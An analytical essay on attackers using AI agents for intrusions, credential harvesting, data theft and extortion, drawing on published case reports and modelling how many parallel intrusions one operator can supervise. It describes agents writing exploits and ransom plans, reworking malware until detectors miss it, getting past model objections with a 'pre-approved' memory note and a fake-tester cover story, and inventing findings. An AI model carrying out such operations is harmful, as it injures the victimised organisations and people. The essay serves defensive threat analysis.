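The attacker described in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) typed very little. A typical order was "recon this". Claude researched the exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote exploit code, checked that the access worked and collected data. After each successful breach, it drafted a report on how it had got in and what the data might be worth. The researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical skill that the attacker seemed to lack.

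The attacker certainly authorized the break-ins in the sense that he wanted them and is responsible for them. Like a homeowner who hires a locksmith, he could judge the result without understanding the method, because he could tell whether the agents had got in and come back with data. He probably could not have judged whether an exploit would crash a server or set off an alarm, so an approval gate before each exploit would only have delayed the agents. His orders were also so vague that there was often no specific exploit to approve when he gave them.

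A person like this can authorize a goal but can contribute little to the method. His consent makes him answerable for whatever method the agents choose, but it doesn't improve that method.

Useful judgment does not always require technical skill, though. Cisco Talos describes a man who ran a bulk email operation through an AI model and took little interest in the code it wrote. But he knew the email business well enough to recognize that a report showing all 2,050 messages delivered was implausible, and he repeatedly made the model diagnose its own work. A novice hacker who has never seen the inside of a company network doesn't know what normal results look like there, and so has no similar basis for checking an agent's report.

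Talos concludes that an attacker's skill still largely determines what they achieve with AI. This attacker breached fourteen companies, but the logs contain no proof that he ever made money from the stolen data, and his mistakes exposed him. He left his files on someone else's server and once asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name and location. His case suggests that agents can make up for a lack of skill in breaking in more easily than in profiting from it or staying hidden, though it is only one case.

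### What one stolen credential can authorize

Before approving the use of a stolen credential, an operator should know whose account it is, what it can access and whether its owner would notice. Often nobody knows what an account can access until someone logs in, so operators tend to give approval before they have the information that would justify it.

The problem is worst in the cloud, where a company rents computers and storage from a provider such as Amazon and manages them through accounts. An access key is a credential that lets a program act as one of those accounts. Some accounts can read stored passwords, create new accounts or grant themselves further rights, so one credential can lead to others. If each credential led to three more, three rounds would produce 39 new credentials. An operator who approved "using the stolen credentials" when only the first was known would have approved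 all 39 new ones as well.

An intrusion that the security firm Sygnia investigated began with one such key. As Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, recounts, the attacker obtained it through weaknesses in an application that was open to the internet. AI-assisted workflows then pursued four tasks at the same time:

- searching the victim's cloud for more passwords and keys
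- creating backdoors, including new accounts and new keys
- copying data out of databases
- disrupting services to show the victim what the attacker could do

The attack took 72 hours, and Sygnia thinks it would otherwise have taken weeks. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* reports that the extortion succeeded.

These tasks have very different consequences. Reading a stored password changes nothing on the victim's side. The victim can delete a new account after finding it. But the attacker also purged queues of messages waiting for processing, which is much harder to reverse. If the attacker gave the agents one general permission to use what they found, that permission covered purging the queues as well as reading passwords.

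Nobody outside the operation knows whether that happened. Sygnia was responding to an incident at the victim, whose systems would hold no trace of the attacker's approvals. The pace did not rule out supervision, because a few minutes' review before each of the four tasks would barely have slowed a 72-hour operation.

Other intrusions left less time. In a cloud breach described in Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, the attackers gained administrator rights in under ten minutes and compromised 19 separate identities in all. At its longest, GTG-1002's review before exploitation took about as long as this entire escalation. The attackers' script also tried to enter accounts with made-up numbers. Someone reading the plan carefully should have spotted those, which suggests that nobody did. (Affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group took about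 three hours to get from one developer's stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud.)

Lateral movement can be just as quick. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that an intruder planted backdoors on three servers at an internet provider within 13 minutes. An operator who wanted to approve each server separately would have had about four minutes for each, including the time the agents needed to work.

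Sometimes the new access also differs in kind from the old. In one intrusion that Unit 42 investigated, the attacker left tactical decisions to agents that revised their plans as they went, and the agents obtained master keys to the victim's cloud AI systems. An operator approving use of the original access would not have known that the agents would go on to obtain these keys.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an intrusion that probably spread beyond its first victim. A financially motivated attacker broke into an organization's cloud and used it to build a system for scanning for vulnerabilities and harvesting credentials. According to CyberInsider, the system consisted of an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and prewritten instructions for the agents. The attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours and, according to SiliconANGLE's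 *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, stole thousands of credentials in that time.

Nobody could have reviewed these credentials individually. If "thousands" meant only 2,000, a reviewer would have had under 11 seconds for each, even with no time set aside for building the system. Troubleshooting also ran without an operator. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own internet addresses, which suggests that the agents were using the victim's cloud to attack other organizations. If so, the decision to exploit one victim's access had also become a decision about new targets, which the scanner found.

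Approving every login would be impractical at this speed, but an operator could avoid granting blanket permission by having agents stop for approval only when a credential would let them do something new, such as create accounts or delete data. GTG-1002's separate approval for "particularly sensitive systems" may have worked somewhat like this. This kind of check fails if the agents don't recognize the step that should trigger it.

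### Writing the rules in advance

The attacker in Google's case had written the agents' instructions before the harvesting began. GTG-20006 relied on standing instructions over a longer period. Anthropic found that this operation targeted more than 20 organizations, and links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. Agents ran the operation's phishing, which tricks people into giving up access to their accounts. The agents researched and registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims. The operator stepped in mainly to revise "skills", the files that tell Claude Code how to carry out a type of task.

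Another set of agents watched for security products that detected the group's malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic describes this loop as running autonomously until it met a condition that someone had set beforehand.

Writing rules in advance gives the operator real control. In one respect it is better than approving steps as they come up, because the operator can take as long as necessary over a rule and the agents can then apply it at any speed. But the operator has only general information when writing the rule, and must anticipate odd servers or misleading results without knowing which ones the agents will meet. The operator's power to stop things is also indirect, since revising an instruction can improve the next run but can't undo emails that have already been sent.

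Anthropic's remark about revising skills concerns GTG-20006's phishing, and doesn't necessarily apply to the rest of its activity. For the break-ins, Anthropic writes that the AI ran commands on victims' systems, harvested credentials and moved through networks "under the actor's direction", which could mean close instruction at every step or one general order.

The French-speaking operator with 9,180 hosts worked from rules too. Cisco Talos recovered a file of standing instructions for the agents to be as thorough as possible, research each service before writing code for it and keep a log of invalid credentials. A separate permission file listed 121 patterns of commands that the agents could run without asking. Some of these commands checked stolen credentials against the services they belonged to. Because a pattern describes only the form of a command, the same approved check would run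 whether the credential came from a hobbyist's website or a hospital.

Some rules place no limit on what a model can attack. A Russian-speaking fraudster in the Talos study wrote into his model's permanent memory that all targets were "pre-approved". He wanted the model to stop objecting, and the sentence excluded no targets. An apparently legitimate bug hunter in the same study gave an agent a file of rules that could restrict it. The file listed the hosts the agent could test and the domains it had to leave alone, ruled out whole classes of vulnerability, and allowed only tests that needed no login.

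### How much investigators could see

Some investigators learned about these operators from the operators' own words, while others had only the traces the attacks left on victims' systems.

| Case | Main evidence | Seen directly | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 companies | Session logs from the server he used | His orders and what the agents did with them | How much he understood |
| BOSSAI | Over 90,000 files on the operator's server, including the agents' conversations | His instructions, and the copying between agents | His motive, and which targets he would have wanted |
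| GTG-10007 and GTG-20006 | Anthropic's view of how they used Claude | The workflows the agents ran | Decisions made outside Claude |
| French-speaking operator | Instruction files, tools and output, but no conversations | The rules and permissions | Whether anyone watched the agents run |
| Sygnia's cloud case | Traces of the intrusion at the victim | The attacker's actions and their timing | The use of AI, and every human approval |
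| Google's credential case | An investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident responders | The chatbot, prompt and instructions behind the system | How closely the attacker supervised it |

Sygnia had to infer that AI was involved at all. Elektrine's *Sygnia* lists the signs as scripts the attacker had created, structured reports and parallel activity. Together these make a reasonable case for agents, although ordinary automation can also run tasks in parallel. They are very weak evidence of what the person behind the intrusion decided.

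In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a Bitdefender investigation from November 2026, Baciu tries to learn more from the timing of commands. Someone using the 3AM ransomware had broken into a group of UK schools. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, regardless of how much of the command had changed. In one sequence, a complete rewrite came 47 seconds after a small edit, faster than Baciu would expect from a person typing. Moving on to a new task took minutes. He thinks this pattern fits a person choosing each next step and a model handling the retries.

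The reading is plausible, but an agent working alone might also slow down between tasks, such as when it waits for a long job to finish. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's machine, and Baciu acknowledges that he cannot even tell whether someone was copying commands and results by hand between a model and the schools' network. The BOSSAI operator moved text between his agents by hand, and only files from his own server revealed it.

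## Taking data and extorting victims

An operator can easily back out of most break-ins by abandoning the foothold and leaving the stolen passwords unused, and the victim can then fix the flaw and change the passwords. But once a copy of the victim's data has left the network, the victim cannot get it back.

Extortionists commonly promise to delete stolen data if the victim pays, but they may be unable to delete every copy. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report moved stolen material through six kinds of channel, including consumer cloud storage, a private storage server and the messaging service Telegram. An operator who lets agents decide where copies go may not know how many exist, so the promise could be false even if the operator intends to honor it.

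Extortion also brings the operator into contact with the victim. Until then, the operator usually benefits from avoiding detection. A demand reveals the break-in, invites a reply and gives the police a payment address or email account to investigate. It also gives the victim direct evidence that the attacker's side made a decision, though a ransom note does not show whether a person or a model wrote it.

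### Who chooses what to take

Data theft involves choosing what to search, copy, keep and publish. The first two choices require knowledge of the victim's systems, and the last two require knowing what the data is worth and to whom. People can make these choices in a different order. GTG-1002's operators, for instance, approved the final exfiltration targets only after the agents had extracted and sorted the data.

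The table shows who made each choice in four other operations that Anthropic has described. GTG-2002 was a criminal who extorted organizations in 2025. GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for the ShinyHunters affiliates. GTG-50029 was a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. GTG-20006 is the Russian espionage operation that phished Ukrainian officials.

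| Operation | What to search | What to copy | What to keep | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Agents, guided by the operator's written priorities | Agents | Agents sorted the data for sale; no account of who chose what to keep | The ransom notes threatened publication; Anthropic reports none |
| GTG-50014 | Operators set a broad goal and agents worked out where to look | Mostly agents | The group stored data for reuse and sale; no account of who chose | Operators, who put one victim's data on a public website |
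| GTG-50029 | The operator, with agents scouting | Agents, after the operator pointed them at an exposed search function | The operator, who loaded the data into a search tool | The operator |
| GTG-20006 | The operator chose each target | In part, scheduled jobs that ran with no human involvement | Agents organized the data; no account of who chose | Anthropic reports none |

Agents did much of the searching and copying, but Anthropic attributes every publication of stolen data to a person. The hacktivist's publication was the most elaborate. Agents took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. The operator combined stolen material with data from older breaches and published a dark-web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement. Anthropic mentions no ransom demand, so publication seems to have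 been the goal.

The choice of what to keep is the least documented, perhaps because operators rarely have to make it any more. Instead of deciding what to take with limited time and storage, an operator with agents can copy everything and have a model sort it later. *ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026) reports findings from the security company Positive Technologies that an extortion group called TITAN advertises a tool for this sorting. The group says the tool ranks stolen documents by confidentiality, picks out the most embarrassing files, looks for signs of tax evasion, and handles up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour.

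That would be about 194 megabytes per second, far more than a language model could plausibly read closely. If the claim is true, the tool probably discards most files based on their names or types. TITAN also has an obvious reason to exaggerate. But in chats that leaked from a hosting provider, members of another group, The Gentlemen, discussed building something similar, so there is real interest in such a tool.

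When data is sorted after the theft, the operator's decision comes too late to protect anyone. Once an agent has copied a hospital patient's record, the patient is exposed whether or not the operator later finds the record useful.

### Tokens from 40 companies in 34 hours

GTG-50014 covers several clusters of criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and demanding money not to leak it. The clusters used their own tools and routines but had similar methods and goals. Once inside a network, attackers of this kind typically go straight to the databases to look for customer information.

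One affiliate seemed to specialize in reaching companies through their suppliers. After breaking into a provider of online software, it extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. In about 34 hours, it also copied a store of login sessions containing more than 2,100 sets of tokens from more than 40 corporate tenants. Agents did nearly all of the work. A tenant is one company's separate area in a shared cloud service. A token shows that a user has already logged in, so a thief who holds a valid one may be able to act as that user without the password.

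If the 34 hours cover the whole job, they allow about 58 seconds for each set of tokens, too little for a person to consider them one by one. They also allow about 50 minutes for each tenant, plenty of time to look up a company and decide whether to leave it alone, but Anthropic does not report that anyone did so. The tokens were all in one store, so a single decision to copy it would have covered every company.

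The operators may not have known enough to choose more carefully. They gave the agents general goals, such as using a credential or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The agents then examined the systems, wrote and ran scripts, summarized the results, and repeated this until they finished. Anthropic writes that "very often" the operator may not have understood the victim's systems or how to find the valuable information in them, a cautious inference from how operators used Claude.

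If it is right, the operators could see that an agent had returned a million customer records, but could not easily tell whether the agent had missed a better database or taken the records from a test system.

The operators' ignorance of a victim's systems also matters when they make threats. At an energy company, GTG-50014's operators claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic does not say whether they could. If they were relying on an agent's analysis of an unfamiliar system, the operators may not have known themselves. Even a false claim of this kind can frighten a company into paying.

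### Five decisions in an extortion

Attackers who steal data do not always use it for extortion. GTG-50014's members also resold data and access, and stole money directly. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had infiltrated and extorted. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking operation that later attacked AI companies, took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million, either from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums.

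Someone has to decide whether to extort, choose whom to threaten, set the sum, write the demand, negotiate, and carry out the threat or drop it. The target of the threat may not be the one whose data was stolen. When ShinyHunters-style criminals break into a software provider, for example, they threaten the provider with leaking its customers' data along with its own.

Agents are well placed to help set the ransom because the stolen files often include the victim's financial records. Negotiation depends more on judging people, such as whether a finance director who says the company can't pay is lying. Publishing the data destroys most of the operator's leverage over that victim, but an operator might still do it to make the next victim take the threat seriously. An agent that handles one victim at a time, with instructions to get the most money from that victim, would have no reason to consider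 the effect on later victims.

### The 2025 "vibe hacking" case

The fullest account of agents preparing demands comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). A criminal used Claude Code to steal data from what may have been at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to expose the data instead of encrypting the victims' systems, as traditional ransomware does. Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", in which the operator gives an AI general goals and leaves it to carry out the attack.

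Claude decided which data to take and how to word the demands. It analyzed stolen financial records to decide how much to demand from each victim. The ransom notes demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic writes elsewhere in the same report that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. The notes cited the victim's exact financial figures, its number of employees, and regulations that applied to its industry. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay, with penalties that grew over time.

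Claude also drafted a "profit plan" for each victim. Anthropic published a simulated example in which the victim is an organization with donors. The plan lists four ways to make money: extorting the organization, selling its data, extorting individual donors, or combining these. It includes an estimate of the chance that direct extortion will succeed and ends with a recommendation.

#### What the operator directed

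The operator's main written contribution was a file of standing instructions with his preferred methods, a way of ranking targets, and a cover story in which he was an authorized security tester. Anthropic stresses that the file was only a guide to his preferences and that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions.

Another simulated document summarizes what he asked for: break in using access details he supplied, find valuable data, turn the access into money, set up anonymous channels for extortion, and move on to the next victim. It also notes that he had "disabled confirmations", which presumably means he turned off the requests for approval that Claude Code normally makes before acting.

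Anthropic later contrasted this extortion case with GTG-1002 because humans were "very much in the loop". The profit plans make that easier to believe. They listed options and ended with a recommendation, which suggests that someone else was going to choose, and an agent with full authority to extort would have had less need to write them. The operator most likely chose how to make money from each victim, then left the wording and perhaps the arithmetic to Claude. This is an inference, because Anthropic doesn't describe him making those choices or say how often he rejected a recommendation.

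It is unclear how much the operator could contribute to the choice, since Claude had read the files and produced the estimates. Claude had no evident record of past extortions from which to calculate a chance of success, so that number may have had little basis. The sum could also be wrong in ways that an outsider would miss. For example, the simulated plan lists endowments among the victim's assets, but a charity often cannot spend its endowment freely. An operator who saw only the total would have overestimated how much money the victim had available.

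The simulated ransom note sets out a timed schedule of consequences, including reports to regulators and the exposure of personal data. If a person had to start each step, the schedule had an approval gate. If an agent followed the schedule unless told to stop, the attacker held only a veto, and the agent might have published the data of a victim who paid late at night because he did not stop it in time. Anthropic does not say which arrangement he used, or whether any victim paid.

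### The ten-hour ransom case

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, published in September 2026, documents a ransomware case from the victim's side. The attacker's agents broke through a company's defenses in less than 10 hours. Unit 42's investigators estimate that human attackers would normally have needed about two weeks. During negotiations, the attacker told the investigators that the attack had used frontier AI models and agent software built for hacking.

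The extortionist's admission of using AI is credible for the break-in because investigators found other evidence. Requests went to several models in parallel, agents passed structured notes to each other, and the investigators judged with high confidence that some scripts were AI-generated. The admission alone would be weaker evidence, because an extortionist may boast about AI in the hope that a victim who believes it faces a tireless machine will pay sooner. The admission also does not show whether a person or an AI wrote the messages during the negotiations.

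In a diagram caption, Unit 42 writes that the attacker "sets objectives and makes consequential decisions", but it does not list those decisions. Deciding to demand a ransom would surely count as one, but this is an inference from the caption, not a documented event.

The attacker's decision to have an agent leave an 80-page technical audit of the company's security on its network is better documented. The audit included dozens of the flaws that the attack had exploited. In the 2025 case, the simulated ransom note had instead offered a security assessment in return for payment. This attacker probably left the audit to prove how deep the intrusion had gone, although Unit 42 does not explain its purpose.

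Unusually, the victim could also check the agents' work by comparing each finding in the audit with its own systems. An invented flaw would have given the company's negotiators a reason to doubt the attacker's other claims. The 80-page audit takes a couple of hours to read, and nothing published shows whether the attacker read it before sending it.

Neither company's account covers the whole extortion. Anthropic could see how Claude prepared the demands in 2025 but reports little about what happened after the victims received them. Unit 42 took part in the later negotiations but has not published the sum, the outcome or how the attacker composed the messages. Both cases are consistent with a person deciding to extort and agents producing most of the written material.

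### Why operators may keep the extortion decisions

Anthropic's 2026 report finds that people have kept "the decisions that matter most to them", including choosing targets, reviewing the results and making money from them. It does not explain why, so the following reasons are inferred from how extortion works.

An intrusion for ransom earns nothing until someone pays, and many victims refuse. The security company Sophos (2026) found that 48 percent of organizations whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom. *AI-Powered Ransomware* (DeGrazia, 2026) summarizes figures from the firm Coveware showing that victims are paying less often, although the sums remain substantial when they do. Income therefore depends on a limited number of conversations with victims. On a demand of $500,000, raising the chance of payment by one percentage point is worth $5,000 on average, a good return on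 an hour of the operator's time.

Operators have more reason to delegate extortion to agents when the sums are small. If agents can cheaply extort hundreds of victims for a few hundred dollars each, no single victim is worth an hour of an operator's time. Anthropic expects lower costs to encourage "higher-volume, lower-touch operations". Demands made without human supervision would then appear first among the smallest extortion attempts.

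A second reason is that a victim who pays has to believe the criminal can keep a promise, usually to delete the data or supply the key to unlock it. An agent that overstates its findings, as Claude did for GTG-1002, might threaten to publish files it does not have or promise a key that does not work, and a skilled negotiator for the victim would ask for proof.

A victim's negotiator might try to manipulate the attacker's agent. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports a July 2026 case from the security company Sysdig in which an attacking agent acted on text planted on the system it was attacking. Negotiation lets the victim send text directly to the agent. An agent with authority to lower the price or release a key would be a tempting target, and its operator might learn of the concession only afterward.

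The risk of arrest could lead operators to supervise an agent's messages to victims more closely or less. Taking payment and talking to victims both leave evidence, and people who negotiate ransoms do go to prison. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Ransomware negotiator jailed for 70 months after he just helped infect victims*, reports the sentence of a man whom victims had hired to negotiate for them while he worked for the attackers. A cautious operator might want to approve every message so that nothing identifying gets out. The attacker who gave Claude his résumé while breaking into 14 companies, for example, would have risked exposing himself by letting the same agent write to his victims. Another operator might prefer to have an agent write the messages because its prose would not contain his own habits and mistakes.

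These reasons are a stronger case for operators making the final decisions than for doing all the work themselves, since they can let a model draft every message and still decide what to send.

### Has an agent extorted anyone by itself?

No published case confirms that an agent negotiated a ransom without supervision. The closest case to an unsupervised demand is the attack Clark calls JADEPUFFER. An agent broke into a company's production server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. It then left a ransom note in the database with a Bitcoin address and an email address. Two minutes later it replaced the note with one that gave the exact number of records.

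Clark concludes that a language model drove the extortion from start to finish. The attack code contained running explanations of its purpose, and the agent diagnosed and fixed a failed login within 31 seconds, faster than a person plausibly could. Trend Micro considers the incident the first to combine a complete agent-driven attack, destructive extortion and a real production target. About seven weeks earlier, another autonomous intrusion had reached a live victim but stopped after stealing data.

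Clark told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, 2026) that a human had set up the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, which may have included an order to demand a ransom and even the wording to use. A human therefore probably decided to extort the victim, but the agent seems to have written and delivered the demand with nobody checking it.

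The ransom demand was poor. The text Clark reproduces names no sum, so the victim would have had to email to learn the price, and whoever answered would have had to set it. The Bitcoin address is a well-known example from technical documentation. The model may have repeated it from its training data, in which case any payment would have gone to a stranger. But the address also belongs to an active wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator could conceivably have supplied it. Clark leaves both possibilities open. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) counts the lack of a payment address among the signs of an unskilled operator, which is a stronger claim than Sysdig's evidence supports.

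The encryption key was a worse problem because paying the ransom would not have recovered the records. The agent generated the key at random, displayed it once and, according to Clark, never saved or sent it. The agent also wrote in its code that it had backed up the data before deleting whole databases, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. An operator who reviewed and understood the plan would have noticed that it left no way to restore the data in return for a ransom.

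ZeroFox, another security company, reports that the next JADEPUFFER campaign fixed the lost-key error and used a ransom note more like those of established groups. It attributes the changes to deliberate learning by the operator, on a development cycle of about three weeks. If so, the operator exercised control by correcting the tool between attacks, after the error had already harmed the first victim.

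The evidence on negotiation is thinner. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* states that attackers use generative AI to overcome language barriers and win higher payments. In CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, Sherrod DeGrippo of Unit 42 also lists ransom negotiations among the tasks AI has reached, but adds that attackers are still automating "piece by piece". Neither source describes a particular negotiation or identifies who approved the messages. A victim would struggle to find out, because a message written by a model looks the same whether or not a person approved it, so proof would have to come from the attacker's records.

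## How many intrusions one operator can supervise

An operator can't answer agents working on other victims during the few minutes it takes to read a ransom note or approve a break-in. This hardly matters with two or three intrusions under way. GTG-1002 had about thirty targets, and the more that were active at once, the more often two sets of agents would have needed an answer at the same time. Robotics researchers studied a similar problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to run several robots. Their basic formula has only two inputs, and Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 gives rough values for both.

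### The fan-out model

The first number is neglect time, which is how long an agent or robot can work usefully before it needs the operator. The second is interaction time, which is how long the operator spends on one agent each time it needs attention. Fan-out is the number of agents or targets that one operator can supervise at once. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined it as the length of the whole cycle divided by interaction time, which comes to:

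fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for 30 minutes and then requires 10 minutes of a person's time. While it works, the person can attend to three others, so one person can supervise four robots.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) assumes that the robots are identical and independent, so no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Even under these assumptions, the result is only an upper bound on how many robots one person can supervise. For mixed teams, the paper instead tests whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. One robot that needs too much attention can make a team unworkable even if the team's averages are acceptable.

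Separate intrusions are fairly close to independent, since progress at a bank rarely depends on progress at a chemical company. They are less likely to be identical, and they can fail together. For example, one banned account could stop work on several victims at once.

Fan-out also depends on the operator's standards, because neglect time ends when performance drops below the level the operator will accept. A criminal who doesn't mind crashing servers and overlooking databases can ignore his agents for longer than a spy who wants to stay hidden. His fan-out is higher with the same agents only because he accepts worse work.

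Neglect time is hard to measure in advance. Olsen and Wood's 2004 study, *Fan-out*, first placed simulated robots at random points in a maze and timed how long each ran before it got stuck. These times were consistently longer than people actually left the robots alone. Users saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early, or gave them short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring how long a robot kept making progress after each command.

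Eight people then raced for cash prizes, each using 18 robots to search a maze for ten targets. The average number of robots moving at once was 1.5 for the simplest type, 2.9 for robots that could bounce off obstacles and 5.1 for robots that could plan a short way ahead. Even with the planning robots, about 13 of the 18 were idle on average. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for planning robots rose to 9.1.

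In another race, the researchers made the simplest robots three times as fast, and fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9. A faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner and needs help again. The same should hold for agents that get faster without needing less supervision, because they reach the next approval gate sooner while the operator reads no faster.

### GTG-1002's timings in the formula

To apply the formula to GTG-1002, treat each target as one robot, however many agents are working on it. The agents' working time stands in for neglect time and the operator's review for interaction time. Anthropic gave ranges for two stretches of work, exploitation and a database theft. The "low end" in the table pairs the shortest agent run with the longest review, and the "high end" does the opposite. The last column answers a related question, how many operators thirty simultaneous targets would keep fully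 busy:

operators = 30 × interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

| Stretch of work | Agents (minutes) | Operator (minutes) | Fan-out | Operators for 30 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation, low end | 60 | 10 | 7 | 4.3 |
| Exploitation, middle of both ranges | 150 | 6 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Exploitation, high end | 240 | 2 | 121 | 0.25 |
| Data theft, low end | 120 | 20 | 7 | 4.3 |
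| Data theft, middle of both ranges | 240 | 12.5 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Data theft, high end | 360 | 5 | 73 | 0.4 |

The published timings are therefore consistent with anything from one person working part of the day to a team of five. Most of that range exists because Anthropic does not say which review times went with which run times. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long ones, fan-out would be between 19 and 31 for both kinds of work, and thirty targets would need one or two operators.

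Nobody outside Anthropic and the group can check these results against the real staffing, because neither the number of operators nor the number of simultaneous intrusions has been published. Anthropic mentions "multiple simultaneous targeted intrusions" and refers to operators in the plural, but thirty simultaneous intrusions is an assumption chosen to test the limits.

The true fan-out was probably lower than the middle rows suggest, for two reasons. First, an agent's working time counts as neglect time only while the work is useful, and Claude sometimes invented findings. An agent that made up a password ten minutes into a three-hour run needed the operator at minute ten, but did not stop for input until much later. Olsen and Wood found the same overestimate with their robots. Second, the operators may also have checked results outside Claude, where Anthropic could not see the checks.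 If a proper check took 30 minutes instead of six, the fan-out for exploitation would fall from 26 to 6.

If agents did the same exploitation work in 75 minutes instead of 150, the fan-out would fall from 26 to between 13 and 14, unless the operator also got faster or dropped some gates. An attacker who buys a better model to attack more victims could therefore find that approvals have become the bottleneck.

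The total reviewing time was probably modest. At six minutes each, even the upper estimate of 180 decisions comes to 18 hours, or about two of the group's working days. An operator could manage that easily if the requests arrived one after another.

### How requests pile up

Requests from separate intrusions arrive whenever each set of agents happens to finish. Sometimes three come in together, and then none for an hour. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, uses it to work out whether human reviewers can keep up. In the simplest version there is one reviewer, requests arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. If "load" is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up, the average wait before a review starts is:

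wait = review time × load / (1 − load)

With six-minute reviews, the average wait is 6 minutes when the operator is busy 50 percent of the time, 14 minutes at 70 percent, 24 at 80 percent and 54 at 90 percent. Raising the load from 50 to 90 percent therefore makes the wait nine times as long.

At the middle timings for exploitation, 13 targets produce a load of 50 percent and between 23 and 24 produce 90 percent. At the fan-out of 26, the load is 100 percent. The operator then has no spare time and the formula gives no finite wait, so fan-out is a poor number to plan around. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. At these timings, about 18 targets would produce a 70 percent load.

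The simple formula overstates the delay near the limit because it assumes an endless supply of new requests, whereas agents waiting at a gate do not send another request until they get an answer. Allowing for this, one operator running thirty targets at the middle timings would be busy about 95 percent of the time, and each request would wait 34 minutes on average. The agents would spend nearly a fifth of their time waiting.

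The delay might not matter to a spy with months to spare, but it matters more when the agents already have a foothold that defenders could find, or a stolen credential that may stop working. For GTG-1002, the end of the working day may have caused longer waits than the queue did. Given the group's office hours, a request that arrived just after 6 p.m. on a Friday could have waited 63 hours, until Monday morning.

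### When the operator loses track

The queue formula covers requests that the operator knows about. Cummings and Mitchell added the delay that occurs when nobody notices a problem. They put both kinds of waiting into the fan-out formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In an experiment to measure the delays, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. They trained for at least 90 minutes and then flew two half-hour missions, one with seven events that forced them to change the plan and one with 13. Three people worked at each of four levels of computer help. At the lowest level, the computer showed the schedule as a table of text. At the highest, it armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds.

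On average, a drone that needed help waited 35 seconds in a queue, and the operator then took 82 seconds to deal with it. When the operator had not noticed that a drone needed help, the delay averaged 264 seconds. Delays of this kind accounted for 63 percent of all waiting on the easier mission and 72 percent on the harder one.

Including the delays cut the predicted fan-out on the harder mission by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the kind of computer help. The reduction was 36 percent even in the veto condition, where the computer did the arming and firing. More help was not always better, because at the second-highest level, where the computer predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. With only three people at each level, the exact percentages deserve little weight, but people concentrating on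 one problem could plausibly miss another.

As a rough illustration, the same reductions would bring the fan-out of 26 for exploitation down to between 9 and 17. The comparison with drones is imperfect. An agent at an approval gate alerts the operator that it needs something, which should shorten the time before anyone notices. But the operator has to notice unprompted when an agent repeats a failed login or builds on an invented finding.

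People can miss even an agent's announcements. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organization who regularly ran several AI coding agents at once. Some had failed to notice when an agent stalled or asked for input, or had forgotten which session was doing what. Eight of the 14 typically ran three sessions, and participants' usual maximums ranged from three to eight, although one described handing small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions. Another, who ran five or six at a time, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

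### Experiments with more agents

Long and colleagues then tested whether a better display would help. Sixteen developers each worked on two small software projects for 20 minutes, once with their usual kind of tools and once with a planning aid and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. With the new tools, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.3, and developers finished 63 percent more tasks per minute. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

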